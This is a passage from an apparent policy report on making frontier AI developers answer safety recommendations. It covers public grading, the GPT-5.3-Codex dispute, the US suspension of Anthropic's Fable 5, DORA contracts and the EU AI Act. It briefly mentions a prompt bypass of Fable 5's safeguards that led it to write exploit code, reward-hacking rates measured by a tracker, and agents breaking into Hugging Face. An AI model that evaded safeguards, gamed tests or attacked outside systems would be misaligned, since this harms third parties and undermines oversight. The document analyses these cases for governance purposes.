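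Attorney General Rob Bonta's later lawsuit combined accusations of unlawful conduct and inadequate answers, neither of which a court had tested. On 16 November California sued OpenAI, alleging that it had created a public nuisance and violated the state's Unfair Competition Law. In its complaint, the state also said that OpenAI had answered subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. OpenAI replied that it had published a detailed technical report, commissioned an independent one and would continue to engage constructively with Bonta's office. The public cannot judge whether OpenAI's answers were adequate without seeing the subpoenas and the full answers.

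### Grades from outsiders

Most public naming of AI developers comes from groups that cannot require them to reply. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, publishes grades twice a year. For the summer edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, from tests for dangerous capabilities to protection for whistleblowers. Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which each received a C. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

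When the first edition appeared in 2024, the institute's president, Max Tegmark, said its purpose was "not to shame anybody" (IEEE Spectrum's *Leading AI Companies Get Lousy Grades on Safety*). The summary of the 2026 edition, however, lists reputational pressure as an aim.

There is little sign that the pressure has had much effect on expensive commitments. Of the eight companies graded in both the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions, only Meta received a higher grade, while four companies' grades fell and three stayed the same. The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, all of which the institute had graded repeatedly, had weakened or dropped promises to pause development unilaterally if their models approached dangerous thresholds.

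Over the longer period since 2024, Meta, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all improved their grades. Meta failed that year, and the other two received a D+ or lower. But the institute has changed its indicators, and nobody knows how the companies would have behaved without the grades. The evidence that the grades had little effect is therefore much weaker than Johnson's evidence that OSHA's press releases worked.

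Companies do seem willing to take less demanding steps. Five answered the institute's survey in 2025, which Cumming (2025) called a win for transparency, and five answered for the summer 2026 edition. The institute also makes recommendations to each company, and in July 2026 it advised OpenAI to evaluate the risks of internal deployment before broad internal use rather than after. This was good advice in the month of the Hugging Face attack, but no law required OpenAI to reply.

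Other outsiders publish measurements instead of grades. In December 2026 the startup Gray Swan launched a tracker of how models behave as agents. One test measured reward hacking, where a model exploits loopholes to score well without doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did this 0.8% of the time and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. A developer can rerun a test like this and dispute the number if the tester shares its method, whereas an average of seven experts' opinions is harder to dispute or act on.

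### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a small watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking California's SB 53, which took effect in January and requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as "High" risk for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project said this rating should have triggered special safeguards against misaligned behaviour, such as deception or sabotage, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

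OpenAI denied any violation. It said that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that the extra safeguards were necessary only when a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It had explained this reading in the model's safety report. OpenAI believed that the model lacked such autonomy, based on indirect tests and its own experts' judgement, but admitted that it had no definitive way to measure it.

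OpenAI's safety report, *GPT-5.3-Codex*, contains evidence for both sides. The outside tester Irregular found that the model solved none of the challenges in a benchmark of multi-stage cyber scenarios. But OpenAI wrote that the results of its simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and the US government's testers saw the model make progress on difficult cyber tasks over tens of hours. OpenAI assumed the model had high cyber capability because it could not rule this out, but it did not assume long-range autonomy, which it could not measure definitively.

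This makes the Midas Project's complaint reasonable but does not prove a violation, since improved autonomy may still fall short of the autonomy intended in the framework. California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation. Fortune, which published Nolan's article, later changed the headline to show that OpenAI disputed the claim and moved OpenAI's denial higher in the story. An official notice would have needed to make the dispute this clear from the start.

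In May OpenAI published a *Frontier Governance Framework* with risk tiers for four dangers, including loss of control. It is unclear whether the February complaint influenced this. Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI* reports that by September the Midas Project was alleging that OpenAI had published no such tiers for GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI again denied breaking the law and said the Preparedness Framework was still the basis of its approach to the most serious risks.

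OpenAI began a broad revision of its safety rules in August, but its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the urgency to the Hugging Face incident and to Astra's possible cyber capabilities. By then, state attorneys general had also told the company in a letter that it had failed to confirm that its test environment was isolated (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). Because these events overlapped, it is impossible to say what effect publicity alone had.

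Outsiders who name companies also take risks that a public authority does not. In 2025 OpenAI served subpoenas on the Midas Project and its founder, Tyler Johnston, in connection with Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. Fortune (2025) quotes Johnston's complaint that OpenAI was in effect demanding a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee the group had spoken to about the company's restructuring. OpenAI referred Fortune to a post by its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, about another advocacy group, Encode, and its support for Musk. Whatever the reason for the subpoenas, a three-person group would find such a demand much harder to handle than a regulator would.

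### Punishment without trial

The main objection to official naming is that it punishes a company before anyone has proved a case against it. The judiciary's guidance on coroners' reports, *FAQs Prevention of future deaths PFD report* (2022), says they are not meant as a punishment and do not determine liability. That is true in law, but a hospital still suffers if it loses patients' trust, and so would a developer if it lost a government contract.

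The objection is weak against naming for silence, because the company can avoid it by sending a letter. It is much stronger when the authority has judged an explanation insufficient, since the company did what the law asked and the authority disagreed with it. Several safeguards would reduce the risk of injustice:

- **Notice and comment.** The authority should send the company its draft notice and allow time to correct it. Ten days may be too short to prove innocence in a financial investigation, but it is enough to find a missing email or point out a factual error.
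- **Proportionality.** The authority should weigh the likely harm to the company against the use that readers can make of the information. A late reply about a minor record-keeping problem probably doesn't justify a press release.
- **Court review.** A judge can annul a decision but cannot make people forget a headline, so the company needs a chance to ask for a short suspension before publication. The court would have to decide within days, or every developer would sue to gain time.
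- **Correction.** Errors will happen even on simple lists. Clyde & Co's *Coroners seek new approach to encourage compliance* (2025) knew of at least one body that had replied and still appeared on the coroners' list. A correction should be as prominent as the original notice.

An authority could leave information that could help attackers out of its public notices, as OpenAI did in its public report on GPT-5.3-Codex. For example, it might publish that a developer had refused to repair a known weakness in its filters, but not how to exploit that weakness. The developer should still have to give the authority the full details, because otherwise the developer could use security as an excuse to explain nothing.

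For developers that belong to listed companies, such as Google and Meta, a notice could also move the share price. Showing the company a draft in advance gives its staff information that investors lack. The authority should limit who sees the draft, remind those people that they may not trade on it, and release the final notice to everyone at the same time.

A fair notice would state the recommendation, the developer's alternative, why the authority thought that alternative inadequate, and the developer's reasons for disagreeing. Outside experts could then judge whether the developer was right, which they could not do if the authority published only a name.

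### When companies stop caring

Another objection is that companies get used to being named. The weakened pause promises fit this view, but a simpler explanation is that the publicity never hurt them enough. A developer that expects to lose less from a notice than it would spend on the measure will refuse, however often it has been named before. That loss depends largely on customers and investors, who may react very differently in AI than in other industries.

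Naming all the developers together probably puts even less pressure on each of them. When the best grade is a C+, each company can point out that its rivals are little better. OpenAI made a similar defence against California's lawsuit, saying the suit appeared to single it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. Each of OSHA's press releases concerned a particular employer and a violation serious enough for a large fine, which made that defence harder.

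An authority can preserve some of the effect of naming by doing it rarely, for a specific refusal that the developer can correct. If it has named a developer twice for the same refusal and nothing has changed, a third notice is unlikely to help. The authority should then use its backstop power or, if it has none, report the refusal to the legislature, as the American nuclear safety board can.

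## Why contracts and markets work differently for model developers

A regulator that cannot give orders depends on other people to make a refusal expensive. DORA relies on banks, which can press a technology supplier to change or stop using it. British company law relies on shareholders. Both arrangements rest on assumptions about what these people know, want and can do:

- customers are regulated firms that a supervisor can command;
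- their contracts let them inspect the supplier and leave it;
- they suffer the harm themselves, so they demand the remedy;
- they can switch to another supplier;
- the supplier controls its product throughout;
- investors penalise a poorly justified refusal.

The first five hold fairly well for a cloud company that serves banks. The sixth comes from company law, where the evidence for it is mixed. A frontier developer's customers and investors are in a different position, as the US government's suspension of two Anthropic models in June 2026 showed.

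### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a few trusted organisations for defensive cybersecurity. Amazon researchers later found a way to get past Fable 5's safeguards with prompts. Fable 5 then identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

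On 12 June the government barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using either model. The Commerce Department relied on an export rule about foreign military intelligence, according to 赵 in *当Fable 5全球下架，GLM 5.2逼近Opus 4.8“意义重大”*, which cites Bloomberg. Anthropic needed a licence to give any foreign national access and faced criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed.

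The order took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including the Americans the order did not cover. Its older models stayed available. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the rest of the timeline. On 26 June the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own platforms the next day. Customers who bought it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft had to wait for Anthropic to reconnect those services.

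Customers mostly asked the government to restore access to the models. Two days after the order, more than a hundred cybersecurity and technology executives, from companies including Adobe, Zoom and Google, wrote to the administration that it had taken the best models away from defenders (the people who find and fix weaknesses before attackers use them). Their letter claimed there was no "real risk to justify it", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). The immediate disruption was probably small, because Fable 5 had been out for only three days. In TechTarget's *Anthropic models' foreign national ban exposes AI dependency risks*, Hamilton Mann of the Artificial Integrity Institute said that companies usually know about export restrictions before they build on a product, whereas this order withdrew a product they might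 already depend on.

The government got a change quickly. Anthropic trained a new classifier, an automated filter that blocks dangerous requests, and it stopped the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. It also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary programming. It is doubtful that the public became any safer, because Anthropic reported that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit code. This evidence is the company's own, but a regulator could check a reason this specific in a day or two by giving other models the same task.

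Under a comply-or-explain duty, Anthropic could have given that reason before the government acted. Instead, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive arrived at 5:21 pm without details of the security concern. But if the bypass had been as dangerous as officials feared, it would have been reckless to leave the model online for 60 days while they waited for a written explanation.

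The government also acted directly on Anthropic, without needing its customers, and the models went offline the same day. A DORA suspension, by contrast, goes through the banks and leaves them time to adjust. The case is therefore good evidence that a state can stop a frontier developer's service, but no evidence that customers would do so themselves.

### Customers that a supervisor can command

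DORA's last resort works because a bank has to obey its supervisor. The bank also remains fully responsible for its legal duties when it buys technology from another company, such as a cloud provider.

Frontier developers do have customers in regulated industries. *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) cites a November 2024 survey by the Bank of England and FCA, which found that about three quarters of British financial firms already used AI. Foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that others build on, made up about a sixth of the uses. That share has probably grown since. Anthropic has announced partnerships with two large IT companies, TCS and DXC, to bring Claude to banks, airlines and other regulated industries.

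But most users are outside any supervisor's reach. No financial regulator can tell a software start-up or a student to stop using Claude. Anthropic reportedly has more than 300,000 business customers (Birchall, 2026, *‘This is the least crazy AI is ever going to be’*), and in its protest against the June order it referred to a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

This limit is not peculiar to AI, since a large cloud company also sells mainly to customers outside finance. The bigger difference is what a suspension achieves. A bank that leaves a cloud provider with slow security patches is safer even if the provider never improves. But if the bank stops using a model because its developer runs tests in a leaky environment, the tests continue and everyone else faces the same danger as before. That suspension is useful only if it hurts the developer enough to change its mind.

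### Audit, information and exit rights

DORA does not leave a bank's contract to its bargaining power. Where a technology service supports a critical or important function, Article 30 of the European Union's regulation requires the contract to include:

- unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit for the bank, a third party it appoints and its regulator;
- a duty on the provider to report developments that might materially affect the service;
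- the provider's participation in the bank's simulated attacks;
- a transition period in which the provider keeps the service running while the bank moves elsewhere.

Under Article 28, a bank must also be able to end the contract if there is evidence of weaknesses in how the provider manages technology risk. For critical functions, it needs a tested exit plan. Large cloud companies have adapted. Microsoft offers financial firms a DORA addendum with extra monitoring provisions and additional termination rights for customers that disagree with a material change involving an important subcontractor.

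Developers' standard terms give customers less protection. The June 2025 version of Anthropic's commercial terms, which the website ConductAtlas archived in May 2026, excludes liability for any loss a customer suffers because Anthropic suspends the service. Anthropic may do so if, among other reasons, it loses a supplier it needs to provide access. A customer on these terms would probably have had no claim for the 18 days without Fable 5, and nothing like DORA's transition period.

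In a June 2025 copy of OpenAI's business agreement, the safety clause bars the customer from bypassing any protective measures or safety mitigations. This is sensible, since a customer who disables a filter can endanger others. But the clause gives the customer no say in whether the filter is good enough.

Inspections are also rarer than DORA's wording suggests. Large AI providers commonly satisfy audit rights with certificates from outside assessors, according to ConductAtlas's analysis of OpenAI's data-protection terms. Anthropic offers customers its SOC 2 Type II reports, in which an independent accountant examines whether a company's controls, typically those for security, worked over several months. A bank can learn from such a report whether Anthropic manages staff passwords properly, but is unlikely to learn why the company turned down an evaluator's advice about its test environments.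 DORA itself allows other forms of assurance where an inspection would affect other clients' rights, so offering certificates isn't necessarily an evasion.

Standard terms probably understate what the largest customers get. A bank that uses a model for a critical function must by law have DORA's terms in its contract, and it can negotiate them privately. Some AI companies offer these terms openly, such as the translation company DeepL, whose *DORA Addendum* covers technology requirements, termination rights and cooperation. Such contracts are therefore possible for AI.

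The limited scope of DORA's audit rights is harder to fix. These rights exist so that a bank can monitor the service it buys. Even with a perfect DORA contract, a bank would have struggled to show that it was entitled to inspect the unreleased prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

### Access through a reseller

Many companies use a developer's model without buying it from the developer. A bank might use Claude through Amazon's cloud and have its main contract with Amazon. Under DORA, Anthropic would then normally be a subcontractor. The bank's contract must state whether Amazon may subcontract important parts of the service and on what conditions. Before signing, the bank must also weigh the risks of a long chain of suppliers. But the bank's right to inspect Amazon does not automatically extend to Anthropic.

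CodeRabbit, for example, sells an AI tool that reviews computer code. If a customer resells the tool to a bank, CodeRabbit's *DORA Addendum* treats CodeRabbit as a subcontractor, and the customer cannot transfer its rights to the bank without CodeRabbit's written consent. A bank in this position could have strong rights against a small reseller that knows very little about the model.

A second route to a model also gives little protection if both routes depend on the same developer. LLM Gateway, a service that connects customers to many companies' models, withdrew Fable 5 from both its direct connection to Anthropic and its connection through Amazon. It attributed this to a usage-policy matter with its supplier, then suggested two older Claude models as replacements.

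Resellers could become useful to a regulator, though. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have large compliance departments, are already on the EU and British lists of critical providers, and can stop selling a model. A developer would find them much harder to dismiss than an ordinary customer.

### Who suffers the harm

When a cloud service fails, its customers usually suffer first. A bank whose payments stop will demand repairs without prompting from a regulator, and will probably support a recommendation that makes another failure less likely.

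A customer who used ChatGPT to draft contracts lost nothing when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Suppose a safeguard costs a developer $4 million a year and prevents $20 million of expected harm, including $1 million to the developer's customers. The safeguard is worth having, but the customers would pay at most $1 million for it.

Customers may oppose a safeguard. Mint's *The AI price war is heating up* reports that some Claude users balked at the guardrails on Fable 5. Anthropic also required 30 days' retention of customer data for that model to study attempts to bypass the safeguards, and admitted that the policy had real drawbacks with customers. These examples are few, and Anthropic had an interest in stressing its sacrifices, but they fit the letter in which the executives asked for access and not for stronger filters.

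In the earlier inequality for the company's decision, lost sales were part of pM, the expected commercial cost of refusing. When customers dislike a safeguard, lost sales are also part of K, the cost of following the recommendation. Suppose a stricter filter costs $2 million to build and drives away customers worth $6 million. K is then $8 million, and the lost business gives the developer a reason to refuse.

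This does not apply to every recommendation. Customers have good reason to want agents that don't delete their files or obey instructions hidden in a web page. But they may not notice every fault that harms them. Shelby describes "silent degradation", in which a model keeps answering on time but becomes less accurate, for example because the provider has changed it. A bank could approve the wrong loans for months while its monitoring showed no outage, and it could not demand a remedy until it found the problem.

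### Whether customers can leave

A customer can credibly threaten to leave a provider only if it has an alternative. DORA requires banks to consider, before they sign a contract, whether the provider would be hard to replace and whether they already rely on it for several services.

A model developer's customers can switch suppliers more easily than a cloud company's can. Moving a bank's records and payment systems to another cloud can take years, while a company that uses a model to summarise documents can sometimes send the same request to a different model within an hour. Mint reports that companies now use a variety of models and increasingly use cheap open-weight ones from China for some tasks. Shen (2026) reported at the time, in *Anthropic’s AI blackout gives Zhipu GLM-5.2 a chance to shine*, that the suspension gave these competitors an opening.

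How easily a customer can switch depends on the task. In June, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 scored 74.4 on FrontierSWE, a test of long programming tasks, against 75.1 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. On the harder SWE-Marathon, it scored 13.0 against 26.0 for Opus, as 赵 reports. A customer with routine work could have switched models with little loss, but one that needed help with the most difficult programming would have lost a lot. A hospital or bank that had trained its staff and built its own tools around one model would also lose a lot by switching.

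Marc Warner, who runs the British AI company Faculty, told Birchall that technology markets tend to produce a few winners and that European companies had no ready alternative. Birchall also cites research by the cloud company CUDO Compute in which 43% of UK organisations put cost and performance ahead of concerns about depending on foreign suppliers. If companies will risk losing a model altogether to get better performance, they seem unlikely to give up that performance because a developer refuses to monitor its internal tests.

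Even if customers stop using a model, safety may not improve. They may choose a competitor with the same weakness or an open-weight model with fewer safeguards. They may also switch to another of the same developer's models, as most of Anthropic's were available throughout the suspension. A customer who moved from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 would still have been paying Anthropic, which would have had little pressure to change its company-wide practices.

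### Open weights and internal use

A cloud company runs its service for as long as it sells it, so even if it accepts a recommendation late, it can still install the patch for every customer. A developer that publishes a model can't patch the copies other people run, while one that uses a model only internally can patch it but has no customers for it.

An open-weight developer gives up control of its model when it publishes the weights, and its customers lose much of their leverage over the developer. If a bank runs a free model on its own computers, the developer earns nothing from the bank and loses nothing if the bank stops using it. A supervisor can still order the bank to stop, and may have good reason to, but the developer has no commercial reason to care.

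Open weights solve the problem of sudden withdrawal. A bank with its own copy of the model could have kept using it during an 18-day suspension of the developer's service. Open weights therefore appeal to customers who worry about depending on a developer, so a government that often suspends hosted models may drive customers towards open-weight models, which nobody can switch off.

When a developer deploys a model only internally, it keeps full control of the model. No outsider has a contract for it, and most don't know it exists. The developer could refuse to monitor an internal research agent for a year without losing a sale, and could gain a great deal from the agent in that time if it speeds up work on the next model.

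The June order did apply inside the company, because it covered Anthropic's foreign employees. One of them was reportedly Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. Export law could restrict his use of the model because it applied to people whether or not they were customers. The order was a crude way to supervise internal deployment, since American employees could still use the same model for the same experiments.

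### What investors reward

British shareholders often punished a poor explanation only after profits fell.

Investors in a frontier developer may see a refusal as good management. Suppose a recommended test would delay a release by 30 days, and each day's lead over competitors is worth $2 million. Following the recommendation would cost $60 million, plus the price of the test. In the earlier example without a backstop power, a vague refusal cost $1.1 million on average. An investor interested only in returns would want the developer to refuse and give little explanation.

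Investors sometimes have other interests. Amazon has invested in Anthropic and sells its models, and Amazon researchers found the bypass in Fable 5. *金主反水！Claude 5引爆硅谷AI内斗，国产模型能挑大梁吗？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, cites Axios and the Wall Street Journal and reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with senior US officials, including the Treasury secretary. This is the clearest sign of investor pressure in the case. But the reports do not show that Amazon threatened to sell its stake or cancel its contract, and the models went offline because the government had the power to restrict them.

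That power also matters to investors, who have known since June 2026 that a government can take a developer's best model off the market within hours. If they believe officials are more likely to do this after a poorly explained refusal, they have a financial reason to ask about the explanation. Such investor pressure would support a backstop power but could hardly replace one.

### The same refusal in two markets

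An authority could make the same recommendation to either kind of company. Suppose it finds that a supplier's internal test systems can reach the internet without approval, and recommends that the supplier block all outside connections that staff have not approved. The supplier refuses because this would slow down its engineers, and the authority judges the explanation insufficient.

| | Cloud supplier to banks | Model developer |
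|---|---|---|
| Who hears of the refusal | Financial regulators, who inform the banks | Readers of a public notice, if there is one |
| Why customers might care | An attacker could get from the test systems to their data | An escaping agent would probably attack someone else |
| What customers can check | They can inspect systems connected to their service | They usually get a certificate, and the tests may be outside its scope |
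| What customers can do | Demand a repair, or leave if there is evidence of weak risk management | Negotiate, or use another model |
| Who can force them to act | Their regulator can order a suspension | Nobody, for most customers |

A bank has its own reason to worry as soon as it hears that its cloud supplier has refused a recommendation. It can send in auditors, and its regulator will ask what the bank has done in response. This pressure may still fail if the bank has no other cloud supplier to move to and the regulator is afraid to order a suspension.

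The pressure on the developer usually stops much earlier. The customer reads the notice, sees that the tests have nothing to do with the product it uses, and carries on. A few customers may write to the developer, which can truthfully answer that their data was never at risk.

### Where pressure could still come from

This is too pessimistic about some customers. Mondaq expects banks to ask AI suppliers detailed questions, including how the suppliers govern the development and deployment of their models and how they handle incidents. Compliance and risk departments would ask these questions, as well as purchasing teams. If enough large banks ask the same question about internal tests, a developer may find it easier to fix the tests than to keep explaining them.

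Insurers could have a financial reason to demand precautions that customers don't have. An insurer that covers a developer's liability to third parties loses money when an agent breaks into a stranger's systems, so it has a reason to require monitoring or charge more without it. But the insurer pays only if the law makes the developer liable or the developer settles. It also needs to estimate the risk, which is hard with only a handful of past incidents to go on, and it can protect itself by excluding AI accidents from the policy. A very rich developer might do without insurance.

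Government departments buy enough to make demands, but they don't always demand more safety. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to drop guardrails. A department could instead buy only from developers that answer safety recommendations properly. How departments use their buying power can change with the government.

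Staff are best placed to observe internal deployment. They may know that the company rejected a recommendation, whether the reasons it gave publicly are true, and what its engineers thought of those reasons. They are also hard to replace. In November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave after the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and he returned within days. The episode shows that employees can force a frontier developer to reverse a decision, but not that they would do so over a safety recommendation, especially if they own shares that would lose value from a delay.

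A developer that sold shares to the American public would face added legal pressure, because it would have to disclose material risks and investors could sue over misleading statements. If the developer justified a refusal by claiming that a test environment was sealed when staff knew otherwise, investors could use that claim as evidence. This would make false explanations riskier for the developer, but it might do little about vague ones, since lawyers advising a listed company tend to prefer cautious wording.

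### What the law could restore

Legislators can repair some of these weaknesses without giving an AI regulator the power to order safety measures. DORA forbids financial firms to contract with technology providers that do not meet appropriate information security standards. A similar rule could stop hospitals, electricity companies and government departments from buying models from a developer that ignores safety recommendations. The rule would have to exempt developers that give a good explanation for refusing a recommendation.

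Mandatory contract terms could require a developer to tell business customers when it refuses a recommendation and why. Customers could share one audit, since it would be impractical to let each of 300,000 customers inspect the developer separately. DORA already allows for pools of auditors. The terms would also have to expressly cover internal tests.

A mandatory transition period protects customers from a supplier's sudden exit, but it would also keep the supplier's model running when the model is dangerous. In June 2026, a DORA-style transition would have spared Anthropic's customers the disruption by keeping Fable 5 online during the investigation. A law could require the transition in ordinary disputes and let a public authority end it early in an emergency.

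Resellers could have a duty to pass on notices of refused recommendations, secure audit rights from the developer on their customers' behalf, and stop selling a model when an authority lawfully requires it. This duty would be relatively easy to supervise because a few cloud companies handle much of the trade, but their conflicts of interest would be harder to manage. Google sells its own models alongside those of its competitors, and Amazon has invested in Anthropic. A regulator should not let either company decide alone whether a developer's explanation is good enough.

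Liability rules can make developers pay for harm to strangers, and compulsory insurance can give insurers a reason to monitor developers. Both work best when a court can trace the harm to a developer that can afford the damages. Damages from a catastrophe could exceed the developer's insurance coverage and assets combined.

Competition is harder to create by statute, because a law can require customers to prepare to switch models but cannot provide an equally capable alternative. No contract can recall published weights, so developers have to receive and answer recommendations about an open-weight model before releasing it. For internal deployment, the practical substitute for customer pressure is a public authority with its own right to enter premises, inspect and ask questions.

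## What the EU AI Act requires of a developer that disagrees

The EU AI Act lets the European Commission question frontier developers and examine their models without going through their customers. The Commission's AI Office supervises the developers of general-purpose models, and the Commission has been able to fine them since 2 August 2026. A developer that disagrees with the general Code of Practice accompanying the Act may use other methods and justify them. But if the Commission has requested a particular measure from a developer, the developer may have to take it even if it has good reasons to refuse.

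### The Code of Practice and the alternative

The Act's safety duties apply to models with systemic risk, which in practice means the most capable ones. Their developers must test them, including with simulated attacks, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and their hardware from cyberattacks. Article 55 states these duties as broad principles, and the Code turns them into more specific measures. Independent experts wrote the Code, which came out on 10 July 2025, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Its chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary, and the signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral.

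Under Article 55, a developer that follows neither the Code nor an official European standard must show the Commission "alternative adequate means" of compliance, and the Commission decides what is adequate. Ofcom's codes also take this "adopt or show an equivalent" form.

The Act does not list what the developer's explanation must contain, but the Commission's guidelines on how it interprets the Act give a little more detail. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), the Commission expects non-signatories to demonstrate how they comply and to report their measures to the AI Office. The guidelines suggest a gap analysis, which compares the developer's own measures with those in the Code. A developer that used an internal team instead of outside testers could describe whom the team reports to, how much access it has to the model and what it has found. The analysis would also show if a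 developer had no substitute for outside tests.

A full gap analysis would list where a developer departs from an outside standard, which most published safety policies don't do. But the guidelines offer a gap analysis only as an example, and the developer's explanation goes to the AI Office, not to the public.

PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that Meta refused to sign the Code in July 2025. Meta argued that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter that summer. It therefore made the same safety commitments as OpenAI but had to find its own way to show compliance on transparency and copyright, while Meta had to do so on every subject the Code covers.

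A developer that refuses to sign the Code faces no penalty, but it may receive more requests for information from the Commission. For signatories, the Commission mainly checks whether they keep to the Code. The extra paperwork raises E, the cost of explaining in the earlier inequality for the company's decision, even for a developer whose own methods are excellent.

### Where signatories must justify a departure

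Signatories also have some room to depart from the Code. Its safety chapter requires them to have qualified independent evaluators test a model unless the model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already passed an assessment, or they searched early, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. A signatory that uses no outside evaluator must justify this in the Model Report it sends to the AI Office. It could not simply write that it considered outside tests unnecessary. The AI Office can check whether there was a public call and who answered it.

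The chapter lists protections against model theft. A signatory may replace any of them with a measure that achieves the same objective. It might do so because its computer systems are unusual.

Both provisions concern the Code's general measures, and neither obliges a signatory to answer an evaluator's advice. Suppose METR tests a model and recommends that the developer continuously monitor its internal agents. The developer has met the requirement for outside tests by letting METR test the model. Signatories must include available reports from outside evaluators in the Model Report, so the AI Office may read the recommendation, but the Code does not require the developer to reply to each point.

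The Commission itself seems to have started asking developers how they responded to evaluators' safety recommendations. Its first information requests, in August 2026, covered this, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests*. Nemko sells compliance services, and the Commission has not published the questions. If the account is right, a developer that ignored METR's advice would have to tell the AI Office that it did. This is the closest the Act's enforcement comes to a duty tied to recommendations, but it depends on the Commission choosing to ask.

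### From a question to a fine

The Commission can act on its own initiative, but outsiders can also prompt it. Companies that build products on a model can complain about its developer, and a scientific panel of 60 independent experts can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level. An alert must give facts and reasons but need not propose a remedy, and the developer does not have to answer the panel.

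| Article | What happens | What a developer that disagrees can do |
|---|---|---|
| 89 | A company that builds on the model complains to the AI Office | Nothing yet, since a complaint binds nobody |
| 90 | The scientific panel sends an alert | Nothing yet, since the Commission decides whether to act |
| 91 | The Commission requests documents or information | Ask for more time; a refusal can lead to a fine |
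| 92 | The AI Office evaluates the model | Question an expert's independence; refusing access can lead to a fine |
| 93 | The Commission requests measures | Offer commitments; a refusal can lead to a fine |
| 94 | The developer has a right to be heard before a measure | Respond within a period of at least ten working days, except in urgent cases |
| 101 | The Commission proposes a fine | Answer within a period of at least 21 days, then go to court |

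The August requests were titled "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The title is misleading. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that companies need not answer a simple request about certain AI systems, such as a chatbot built on the company's own model. But the European Commission's *Article 91* obliges developers to supply the information requested about the underlying models, and the request must include a deadline and a warning about fines.

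If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can test the model itself. The European Commission's *Article 92* lets the Office bring in independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code. The procedural rules in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) also let the Commission ask for the model's weights and every level of access that the developer's employees have, and make the developer switch off logs that would reveal what the testers are doing. METR's investigators at OpenAI had much less freedom. According to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), the Commission is also building its own secure test environments.

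### Is a request under Article 93 a recommendation?

*Article 93* of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission "request" that a developer comply with certain duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Under *Article 101*, the Commission can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently fails to comply with such a request. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage applies to any company with a turnover above €500 million.

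A developer has no right to refuse a request under Article 93 by giving reasons, so the request is not a safety recommendation. A reasoned refusal could even make the developer's position worse, since it would prove that the failure to comply was intentional. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* likewise describes Article 93 as a power to require action.

A request from the Commission appears to create a duty to comply, though no court has had to settle the question. Article 101 allows fines for ignoring a request and has a separate ground for breaches of the Act, so the first ground would be almost pointless if requests created no duty. The recital reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169* also lists failure to comply with requested measures among the infringements that deserve a fine. A developer's lawyers could still make an argument from the wording of Article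 93, although it looks weak. The article provides for a formal decision when the Commission makes a developer's commitments binding, but it does not mention one for a request. They could argue that a request therefore creates no duty of its own and that the Commission can only punish breaches of the Act's other rules.

The Commission may request measures only where "necessary and appropriate". Before it requests a measure to reduce a risk, it must have evaluated the model and found a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk. A developer can argue in its defence that the evaluation was wrong or that the measure would do harm. A good enough explanation would meet the developer's duty under comply or explain, but under the Act the developer has to persuade the Commission to withdraw the request or, failing that, persuade the Court of Justice that the request was unlawful.

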